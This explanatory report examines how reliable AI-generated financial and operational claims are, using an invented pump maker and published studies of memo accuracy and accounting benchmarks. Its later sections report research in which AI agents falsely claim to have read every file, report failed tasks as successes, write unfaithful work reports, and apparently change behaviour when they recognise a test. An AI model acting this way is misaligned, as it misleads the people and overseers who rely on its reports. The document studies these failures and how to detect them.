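# How reliable are AI-generated financial and operational claims that cannot be checked against a known answer?

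## What makes a financial or operational claim impossible to check?

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in response to a request. Companies use language models to draft investment memos, forecast revenue, value assets and write up the month's results. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, databases and web services. Accounting firms can already buy an agent for the monthly close, the work of bringing a company's books up to date at the end of each month. *Digits Unveils Agentic Close for Accounting Firms* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a system that books and reconciles transactions as they enter the ledger, then reviews the result and reports on it.

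A claim is one statement in an AI output that could be true or false, such as a figure, a forecast or a report that a task is done. The obvious way to find out how often claims are wrong is to compare them with ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the system being judged. Ground truth is unavailable for many business claims because nobody recorded the answer, finding it would cost more than it is worth, it depends on future events, or no observation could ever supply it.

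Ground truth can also be wrong. In machine learning it usually consists of labels assigned by human experts, who make mistakes, especially when a single claim draws on several long documents. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* proposes leaving the answer key open to challenge. When an AI fact-checker disagrees with an expert's label, it has to supply evidence and a written rationale. An auditor then compares the two cases, and if the challenge is stronger, the researchers correct the key before they score anything. This helps only when there is evidence to compare, and an ordinary company report can easily contain a number that no evidence could confirm or refute.

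### One monthly report, five claims

Take an invented company, a small maker of water pumps, whose finance agent writes a report at the start of October. It contains these sentences:

> Third-quarter revenue was $4.2 million. All 412 supplier invoices were reviewed. Next quarter's revenue will be $4.0 to 4.6 million. The warranty provision should be $310,000. Automation saved 1,100 staff hours.

The $4.2 million revenue figure is unchecked, but anyone with access to the company's ledger, sales contracts and bank statements could check it. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, which underlies the accounting standards of much of the world, describes two kinds of verification. Direct verification means observing the thing itself, as in counting cash, and indirect verification means checking the inputs to a calculation and then redoing it. An accountant would mostly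 verify the revenue figure indirectly, by going through the individual sales and adding them up again.

The invoice claim is also unchecked rather than uncheckable, but only if somebody kept a log. The invoices look the same whether or not an agent opened them, so going through all 412 again would reveal mistakes in them but not whether the first review took place. The record of the agent's tool calls can settle that question. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define an overclaim as a final response that reports work which the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. They count a file as touched when at least one line that occurs in no other file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. By that test, if no line of invoice 287 appeared, the claim about all 412 is false. The log is better for refuting the claim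 than for confirming it, because an agent can see a line of an invoice without comparing the invoice with the purchase order.

An agent's answers about its own work are a poor substitute for the log. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, an auditor may not base a conclusion on inquiry of company personnel alone, and there seems to be little reason to treat an agent's account more favorably. If the company deletes the log, the claim may become permanently impossible to check. Ambiguous wording can also make a claim impossible to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, an audit of what AI developers publish about their own models, found claims that outsiders could not check because the wording was ambiguous, the procedure was incompletely described or the necessary access was missing. For example, "reviewed" could mean opened, read in full, or matched to an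 order and a delivery note, and the claim cannot be checked until somebody specifies which.

The revenue forecast can be checked in January, when the company knows its fourth-quarter sales. The IFRS Foundation lists this as one use of revenue figures, since readers can compare them with earlier predictions and improve how they make new ones. But January is too late for anyone who had to decide on hiring in October, and one quarter's result is weak evidence about the forecasting method. Even if the method is sound, its 90% ranges will miss the actual figure about one time in ten. It takes many forecasts to measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove correct.

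The last two claims can never be fully settled. A warranty provision is an amount that a company sets aside for repairs it expects to owe on goods already sold. No market prices that obligation, and different methods can give significantly different estimates. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* has specific instructions for auditors in that situation. In the IFRS Foundation's words, an estimate of an unobservable value "cannot be determined to be accurate or inaccurate". The repair bills that arrive over the following years are some evidence, but bills of $450,000 could follow either a careless estimate or a careful one and bad luck. The 1,100 saved hours are even harder to check because they depend on how long the staff would have needed without the software, and timesheets record only the time they spent with it.

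### Matching a source and being true

Suppose the accountant looks up third-quarter revenue and finds $4.2 million in the ledger. This confirms that the report matches the ledger, but not that customers actually bought $4.2 million worth of pumps. Checking a claim against a chosen set of documents is a source-bounded check, and it is weaker than checking whether the claim is true.

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) check AI-written memos against companies' official filings. They call a claim "verified" if it agrees with the filings they selected for the same company, period, metric and accounting basis, and they disclaim any stronger meaning. A claim is "refuted" when properly matched evidence directly contradicts it, and "unverified" when the filings cannot settle it. If the only revenue figure in the pump maker's files were $12.3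 million for the year to date, the $4.2 million would be unverified, because a nine-month total does not contradict a three-month total.

Not every scheme draws that line. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for AI answers about places, grades each claim on whether it could have come from the supplied briefing and, separately, on whether it is correct. This is sensible, since misreading a document and making something up are different faults. But the class for bad content from outside the briefing, "hallucination", includes unverifiable claims as well as false ones. Under such a rule, if nothing in the files supported the 1,100 hours, the figure would count as an error because nobody can check it. For claims without a known answer, that choice can determine the whole error rate.

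A true claim can also fail a check because the source leaves it out. This can happen in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which uses a Wikipedia page as the standard of truth.

A claim can also match its source and still be false, which can cost investors money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has charged the crowdfunding company Netcapital with fraud. According to the news story *Netcapital charged by US SEC with fraud for allegedly inflating revenue*, the SEC alleges that the company's consulting agreements, some of them forged, were shams that produced no real revenue and allowed it to more than quadruple the revenue it reported. If that is right, a program comparing the revenue with the agreements could have found support for much of it, even though the revenue was fictitious. The complaint also alleges that the company recognized about $5.1 million of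 roughly $13.9 million in consulting revenue in periods when no agreement existed, according to the InvestmentNews story *SEC accuses crowdfunding firm Netcapital of inflating revenue by 345 percent*. Whether a check would have caught that part depends on the documents available, because the revenue would have failed a comparison with the agreements but could have passed one with the ledger.

The PCAOB's rules for auditors rank evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it. They also require an auditor who relies on the company's own data to test whether that data is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it. The pump maker's auditor would therefore check bank records and letters from customers as well as the ledger. The check would still be source-bounded, but these sources would all support the same false figure only through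 a more elaborate fraud or a less likely coincidence of errors.

### Repeating an answer and being right

Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Many error-detection methods ask a question several times and treat differing answers as a warning, so they can miss an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in every repeated sample. To find these errors, they take the model's default answer, generate 15 more with randomness switched on, and look for cases where all 16 are wrong and mean the same thing.

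Such errors can have a simple cause. Suppose the pump maker's agent computes the warranty provision from the failure rate of a pump the company no longer sells. It may well get $310,000 on every run because every run uses the same wrong input. A long-standing PCAOB auditing principle applies here: more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

Agreement with a second model does not show that a claim is true. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out that two models agree both when they are right and when they accept the same false claim, which the paper calls false agreement. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, no signal derived from a model can establish how far the model's stated confidence departs from its accuracy unless somebody supplies true answers.

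### Putting bounds on an error rate

Even if some claims cannot be settled, it may still be possible to estimate or bound the error rate, which is the share of all claims that are false. A point estimate is a single best figure for that rate. A lower bound is a figure the rate cannot fall below, and an upper bound is one it cannot exceed. All three rest on assumptions, and a bound is of little use unless its assumptions are stated.

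Suppose the pump maker collects 1,000 claims from a year of agent-written reports. An accountant confirms 700 of them, refutes 12 and cannot settle the other 288. Then

12 / 1,000 = 1.2% ≤ error rate ≤ (12 + 288) / 1,000 = 30%.

The lower bound assumes that the 12 refutations are sound. The upper bound assumes that the 700 confirmed claims are true, so it is only as reliable as the documents the accountant used. Dropping the unsettled claims and reporting 12 / 712, or about 1.7%, would probably give the wrong point estimate. It assumes that the unsettled claims are false as often as the settled ones, but the settled ones are likely to be revenue figures and the unsettled ones provisions and hours saved. It is also unclear what should count as a false provision. The IFRS Foundation's answer is to look for errors in the description and in the process behind the estimate, so a count of errors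 among provisions would be a count of faulty methods.

Contradictions in a report give a lower bound on its errors, even without ground truth. If a report gives the same third-quarter revenue as $4.2 million on one page and $4.4 million on another, at least one figure is false. There is no comparable upper bound, since a report can be wrong throughout and never contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for two models judging pairs of opposite claims. Without known answers, shared contradictions give the highest lower bound that anyone can certify, and the only upper bound is loose.

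Random sampling gives another kind of bound, which holds with a stated probability, commonly 95%. The accountant checks a few hundred randomly chosen claims and draws a conclusion about the rest. The sample must be random. Auditors often pick items because they are large or look suspicious, which is a good way to find errors, but the PCAOB does not allow them to project the results from those items onto the whole population.

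### Checkers that make mistakes

Accountants are slow and expensive, so a company may instead use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Smyth and colleagues, for example, give a judge model the agent's finished work and a list of which files came up during the review and which did not, and use it to assess whether the agent claimed too much.

Recall is the share of real errors that such a checker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Judging a checker requires both numbers, because it could get perfect recall by flagging everything or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nothing. Gorbett and colleagues instead treat "true" as the positive verdict, so their false-positive rate is the share of false claims that a model accepts, which is one minus recall as defined here.

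Suppose that 20 of the pump maker's 1,000 claims are false, and that the judge model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 16 of the 20 false claims and 49 of the 980 correct ones, 65 in all. Taking its verdicts at face value would give an error rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections that omit the judge's uncertainty.

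With both rates in hand, the arithmetic runs backwards:

error rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%.

The result is sensitive to the estimated false-positive rate. If the company had put that rate at 6% instead of 5%, the same 65 flags would have given an error rate of 0.7%. This is one reason why *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls for a confidence interval around the corrected figure that reflects the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. To estimate those rates, humans and the judge model grade the same set of items, and the human grades serve as the true answers. The pump maker can assemble such a set for revenue figures, but it has no true answers for warranty provisions and saved hours, so it would have to assume that the judge errs on them about as often as it does on revenue.

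## How often are AI-generated financial claims wrong when they can be checked?

An investment memo summarizes a company's results for people deciding whether to buy its shares, and readers can look up most of the figures in it. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Gong, Luo and colleagues used a program to compare 77,272 claims from AI-written memos with the companies' official filings. The filings contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on which AI agent wrote the memo. Yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

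### How the memo study worked

The researchers chose 30 large American companies, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Home Depot, and 12 quarters. For each company and quarter, they assembled a folder of official documents, such as the report filed with the SEC, the earnings release and the earnings call transcript. Four agents each wrote one memo per folder, for a total of 360 memos per agent and 1,440 in all. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude with Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek with V4-Pro, and Qwen with qwen3.8-flash.

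The researchers asked the agents for memos of 900 to 1,200 words in seven fixed sections and told them to use only the material in the folder. They also prohibited investment ratings, valuation estimates and price targets. The memos therefore mostly restate and interpret figures the companies had already published.

A program split each memo, including its tables, into separate claims and recorded what kind of check each one needed. A revenue figure needs a lookup, a growth rate needs a recalculation, and a statement about why sales rose needs a passage where the company gives that reason. One Apple memo put net sales at $102.5 billion, up 7.9% from $94.9 billion a year earlier. Dividing the rounded figures gives 8.0%, so the check has to allow for small rounding differences.

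A verifier then searched the same folder for evidence about the same metric and period. It worked by fixed matching rules and gave each claim one of five labels. The researchers published all 47 labels for one of the memos, on Home Depot's quarter ending in February 2025:

| Label | When the verifier assigns it | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The figures match the filings | Operating income was $4.5 billion, up 8.5% | 14 |
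| Partially verified | Some figures match, or the evidence is inconclusive | Customer transactions were 400.4 million, up 7.6% | 11 |
| Unverified | The search finds no matching evidence | The average purchase was $89.11 | 4 |
| Not applicable | There is no fact to check | The investment view is constructive | 11 |
| Refuted | The filings contradict the claim | The company did not disclose comparable sales growth | 7 |

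Seven of this memo's 47 claims were refuted, which is much worse than average, and one of the errors could have misled an investor. The memo correctly reports that Home Depot's total sales rose 14.1%, but wrongly states that comparable sales growth, which leaves out things like newly acquired stores, was unavailable. The company's press release listed it as 0.8%. A reader could not tell from the memo that almost all of the growth came from something other than existing stores selling more.

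The researchers sort the errors they reviewed into four patterns: time, unit, context and concept. The pump maker's memo could contain any of these errors. For instance, it could give nine months' revenue as the quarter's, thousands as millions, one division's sales as the whole company's, or cash received as revenue. In each case the number may well appear somewhere in the filings, which makes the error easy to overlook.

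### From wrong claims to wrong documents

A simple formula connects the two error rates. Suppose that each claim has the same probability p of being false, and that one error makes no other error more or less likely. A single claim is then right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in a memo are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Small error rates add up over many claims. If a memo contains 50 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the memo has a 39% chance of having at least one error. Lowering that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about one claim in a thousand.

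DeepSeek's memos had a refutation rate of 1.17% and an average of 48.4 claims. Codex's had a rate of 1.77% and an average of 63.2 claims. The formula gives

DeepSeek: 1 − (1 − 0.0117)^48.4 ≈ 43%

Codex: 1 − (1 − 0.0177)^63.2 ≈ 68%.

The observed shares were 40% and 37%. The prediction for DeepSeek is close, but the one for Codex is far too high because Codex's errors cluster. Codex made about 400 refuted claims in 133 memos, or three per affected memo, while DeepSeek made about 200 in 144 memos, or 1.4 per affected memo. Repetition is one likely cause of the clustering. The seven refuted claims in the Home Depot memo include the same sales-per-square-foot figure twice and the same statement about comparable sales at least twice.

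Because errors cluster in certain memos, Codex ranked worst of the four agents by share of claims refuted but best by share of memos affected. The memo share is more useful to someone who plans to throw out any memo with an error, and the claim share is more useful to someone who will copy single figures into a spreadsheet.

### Errors the labels may have missed

Claude's refutation rate is 1.28%. If every unverified claim were also false, its error rate would be 11.85%. The true rate could be even higher, because this figure counts partially verified claims as correct. In the Home Depot memo, 15% of claims were refuted. That share rises to 23% when unverified claims are included, and to 47% when partially verified claims are also included.

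Some partially verified claims are wrong. The Home Depot memo gives net sales of $39.7 billion for the quarter, but the same paragraph gives $52.8 billion for building materials, which are only part of that total. The memo's three product lines add up to $153.2 billion, close to Home Depot's full-year sales of $159.5 billion, so the agent almost certainly put annual figures into a quarterly summary. The verifier found one of the two numbers in each product-line claim and labeled all three claims partially verified.

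The verifier seems to have missed the same mistake in the memo's table of key metrics, which lists operating cash flow of $19.8 billion for the current period. That is half of the quarter's sales and more than four times its operating income, so it too looks like a full-year figure. The figure matches an official document, and the verifier labeled it verified.

The rate of such misses is unknown because the version of the paper dated November 4, 2026 has placeholders where the results of its audit of "verified" labels should be. Human reviewers did check 200 of the refutations and confirmed 188, so about 6% of those were mistaken. In one known type of failure, the verifier compared a quarterly figure with full-year evidence. The error rate among verified claims could easily matter more than the 6%. If half of all claims carry the verified label and 2% of those are wrong, the missed errors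 would add one percentage point, nearly doubling DeepSeek's rate.

Other checkers accept many wrong answers. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge model on a benchmark of financial reasoning, and only 56.4% of the claims the model accepted were correct. The paper's own system, which uses a language model to organize the evidence and fixed rules to check it, raised that figure to 76.7%. It reached 99.8% on another benchmark, built from facts that companies file with the SEC in machine-readable form. These percentages depend heavily on how many of the claims being checked are wrong, and the reasoning benchmark is harder than looking up reported revenue, so none of them can substitute for the missing audit.

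The measured error rate also depends on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, used two checkers to grade the same 2,000 claims against the evidence behind them. MiniCheck, a small specialized model, marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a judge model marked 11.0%. Finance had the highest share of unsupported claims under both, at 37.5% and 13.5%, so the comparison between subjects seems more trustworthy than either overall rate.

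This makes it hard to say whether 1 to 2% is good. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) ran a different claim checker on reports by professional stock analysts. It flagged 4.72% of one firm's claims, some of them wrongly. A fair comparison would need the same checker and the same kind of report for both AI and analysts.

The problem may persist in newer models. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

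### Closing the books

Restating published figures is easier than producing them. Mercor, which sells expert-written tasks and data for training AI, and Ramp, a financial software company with its own accounting agent, built a benchmark to test how well AI agents produce figures. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, using each company's ledger, spreadsheets and contracts as they stood at the end of a month. Accountants solved every task and wrote pass-or-fail criteria for each, 13.7 on average. An agent gets a short request, such as reconciling two accounts, and has to find the relevant files itself.

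In July 2026 the best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Scores have since risen. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Gemini 4 Argon first at 71.5% (±4.8 points), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, since the leaderboard now uses 100 tasks and averages four runs, while the July results used 160 tasks and three runs.

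Models that meet most of a task's criteria often fail to meet all of them. The researchers ran each model eight times on every task and counted a task as solved only if the answer met every criterion. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share solved on all eight attempts, at 2.6%, or about four tasks. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, which covers the current leaderboard, the best models still complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

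Errors cluster by task here as well. Fable 5 solved 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. The median task has ten criteria, and if Fable 5 met each one independently with probability 56.4%, it would meet all ten on 0.3% of attempts and would have about a 3% chance of doing so at least once in eight. Some tasks are evidently much easier for it than others, which an average over criteria doesn't show.

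The grading is better documented than in the memo study. A judge model graded the answers, and the researchers compared its verdicts on 1,687 criteria with the majority vote of three experts. The judge's recall and false-positive rate, as this report defines them, were 96.8% and 2.6%. After the correction for imperfect checkers, Fable 5's failure rate is still about 44%.

In one published example, an agent did a reconciliation properly but still got the wrong answer. Muse Spark 1.1 was checking how a law firm had recorded costs it had advanced for clients. It compared the firm's list of advances with its general ledger, found a balance of zero in both, and concluded that the accounts needed no dollar adjustment. But the firm had booked $23,500 of outside attorneys' fees as an expense when they belonged among the advances. The two balances matched because both left out these fees. The agent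 had found the bills but never opened the document explaining how to treat them, and its answer met 11 of the 24 criteria.

More often, the agent had the right documents but misused them. The researchers classified 74 failures by the three best models, and reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. Fable 5 also did worse on a smaller budget, meeting 11.8% of the criteria when spending was capped at $1 per task, compared with 55.2% when the cap was $50.

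These failure rates probably overstate how often agents fail at ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers deliberately picked tasks on which three earlier models had scored low. They also left out tasks in which a sensible accountant would ask a question. It is hard to say whether that omission raises or lowers the failure rates, since an agent that guesses when it should ask would do worse in a real office than on the benchmark.

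### The transfer problem

All of these error rates come from claims with known answers. A company that applies them to its warranty provision or its estimate of hours saved is assuming that a model errs about as often on claims nobody can check. The transfer problem is whether that assumption holds.

The pump maker's overall error rate depends heavily on its 288 unsettled claims. If they are false as often as the settled ones, the overall rate is about 1.7%. If one in five of them is false, it is 7.0%. Checking the settled claims more carefully would not show which figure is right. The memo study doesn't help much either, because it did not allow the valuations and price targets that would have been hardest to check.

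Error rates vary a good deal among claims that can be checked. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models questions about SEC filings. Accuracy was 18.60% lower on questions about one company over several years than on questions about a single document, and 14.35% lower on comparisons between companies. In APEX-Accounting, nearly every model did worst in the category that includes accruals, which are costs a company records before the bill arrives. Fable 5 met 51.0% of the criteria there and 59.4% in reconciliations. Benchek and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many steps and the judgment involved, both of which a warranty provision also requires.

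The way models are trained is also a reason to expect them to be less reliable on work that cannot be checked. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This is easiest where a program can recognize a right answer. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, argues that models may therefore become better at work that can be scored automatically than at work that cannot. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to be finished before they are, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check by program. This is one researcher's impression and includes no measured rate, but it fits METR's argument.

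Some uncheckable claims could instead be wrong less often than checkable ones. A forecast with a wide enough range is hard to get wrong, and a cautious provision may be easier to defend than an exact revenue figure. So there is no standard amount a company could add to its error rate on checkable claims to get a safe estimate for uncheckable ones.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, recommends that AI providers report performance separately for each category of task, so that a company can weight the results by its own mix of work. A company whose agents do more accruals than reconciliations, for example, could give more weight to the accrual results. This method does not work for claims about hours saved, because they have no measured error rate.

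Forecasts allow a partial test because they can be checked later. Haque and colleagues had four AI research agents, running on 2025 models such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write reports on 25 large companies, then compared the forecasts with the results. On company financials, Grok had the lowest average error of the four, 17.5%, close to a professional research firm's 17.1%. But its share price targets were off by an average of 50.3% after three months, compared with 22% to 28% for the other three agents. The professional firm was also uneven, with the lowest error on revenue and the highest on free cash flow. If good revenue forecasts are such a poor guide to the accuracy of price targets in the same report, they are also weak evidence that a provision or an estimate of saved hours is right.

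## Can an agent's report of its own work be believed?

The pump maker's finance agent reported that it had reviewed all 412 supplier invoices. In a large test of similar jobs, most agents' claims to have read every file were false.

### Files the agents never opened

OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, consists of five jobs. Two involve documents: vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and turning a software team's 519 backlog documents into a planning brief. The other three are code reviews of 100 to 221 files each. Each of the eight proprietary models could take in all of a job's files at once, so those models had no need to skip any. The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each job, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers prompted each agent to describe the scope of its review and did not pressure it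 to exaggerate.

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. A judge model found that the agent falsely claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. In total, the agent misled the reader in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs when the researchers repeated the judging, so its verdicts are at least consistent.

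| Model | Runs with unread files | False claim | Silence | Gap disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
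| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs with unread files.

Across all the models, 409 reports falsely claimed a complete reading, while 366 runs touched every file. Even if the reports from all 366 of those runs claimed a complete reading, the claim would have been true only 47% of the time.

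Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. A true report can be almost as misleading if it leaves out what the agent didn't do. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program. It had, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and Terra had never opened 85 of the modules.

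Leaving files unread led agents to miss defects that the researchers had planted in each job, such as a customer's card number copied to an outside vendor. Agents that falsely claimed a complete reading missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Some of that difference may be because the two groups had different mixes of easy and hard jobs. More direct evidence is that agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% otherwise. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 76.8% of defects, but their readers knew that the review was unfinished.

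One possible remedy is to divide the work among subagents, which each do part of the job and report back to the main agent. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. Reviews were incomplete in 342 runs without subagents and 195 with them, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Across all runs, misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% because the agents read more files, although they were no more open about the files they had missed.

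These percentages are not estimates for invoice reviews, and none of the jobs was bookkeeping. The researchers made the jobs long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Still, going through 412 similar documents is tedious in much the same way as going through 240 proofs.

### Newer models

Companies have released new models since that test, including the one announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). There is some evidence about how these models report on their work, but no one has repeated OverclaimBench on them. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes stops early on long tasks and ends with a list of what remains, which is annoying but better than falsely claiming to have finished.

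Other evidence is less encouraging. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a published account of how the company tested the model, describes it as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false. Overclaiming is a different fault, since it happens without any such instruction. Training against false reports has also had limited success. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had rewarded an earlier model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

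Developers' own tests can also make a model look much more honest than OverclaimBench does. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's system card gives it a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. Both figures could be right, because the tasks differ, but a buyer who saw only the 4.6% would expect far fewer false reports than Smyth and colleagues found.

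Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a finding from the Mythos 5.2 system card that awareness of being tested seemed to shape the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

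### Failures reported as successes

An agent can also read everything it needs and still fail at the task. A false success is an agent's claim that it has completed a task when the state of the system shows it has not. For instance, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the airline's database has no record of a refund.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false reports of success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. A program had already compared the final state of each database with the correct one, so whether a conversation counted as a success did not depend on what the agent wrote. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, they reported 45% to 48% of their failures as successes. Because agents usually succeeded, these false reports made up only about 6%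 of all conversations.

Only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks were false successes. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the state of the system independently, which suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can verify them. But the 3% figure is based on 15 cases from one domain, and the telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways. Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

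A second set of tasks used simulated apps, such as email, payments and shopping. Advani studied 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded its own verdict in a database, and in 75.8% of them the agent had recorded success. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the exact rate may not apply to current agents. A more lasting lesson comes from the runs Advani had to leave out, in which two of the four agent designs recorded success every time they finished, whatever had happened. If an agent like that produced the green check marks on the pump maker's dashboard, they would give no information about whether the work had succeeded.

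### Why judge models missed the failures

A company could use a judge model to read the agent's transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with five different prompts and scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

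No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even when given the full specification of the task, including the actions the agent should have taken. The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated conversations with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. False successes end with the same confident language. In the app tasks, which had no closing messages, the judges seemed to take a long series of actions as a sign of success, and the best score was 0.54. Polling several judges would not necessarily help, since they may share the same weakness.

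Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that count words and word pairs in a conversation and learn which ones tend to accompany false successes. One of them scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. A company that reviewed the 10% of conversations this classifier rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. About half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms.

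The classifier scored higher on the app tasks, at 0.95, but there it had to separate false successes from failures that the agent had recorded as failures. Reading the agent's recorded verdict would be enough to do that perfectly. The 0.83 is therefore the better guide to how well such a program would work as a monitor.

The classifiers also need past conversations already labeled as real or false successes. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the average score fell to 0.70 or less. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one classifier to 0.83. But a company that can label outcomes by checking its database could often check every outcome that way, so a classifier is mainly useful when each check is slow or expensive.

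Newer judge models can do much better if they compare individual claims with the record of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's records did not support. The paper's detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, checks each claim in a report for known kinds of error. It had a recall of 87.0% and a false-positive rate of 2.2%. The same model had a recall of 59.7% when it was given the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

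Those figures imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims in the detector's test was unfaithful, compared with an error rate of between 1% and 2% in the investment memos. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues count unsupported claims as errors and the memo study does not. Still, a company should be wary of assuming that an agent reports on its own work as reliably as it reports published revenue.

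A judge model can be unreliable even when it has the log of an agent's actions. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, claims from coding agents' reports and the actions those agents had taken. On a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, the model accepted 67%, while a human reader accepted 36%. The model rejected 41% of the claims that the human rejected and 19% of those that the human accepted.

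### Reading the record instead

The company can check many operational claims without a judge, because the answer is already in a log or a database. To check the invoice claim, the pump maker would take a list of the quarter's invoices from its accounts payable system, not from the agent, which may have overlooked some. A short program would then search the agent's tool output for text unique to each invoice and print the invoices with no match.

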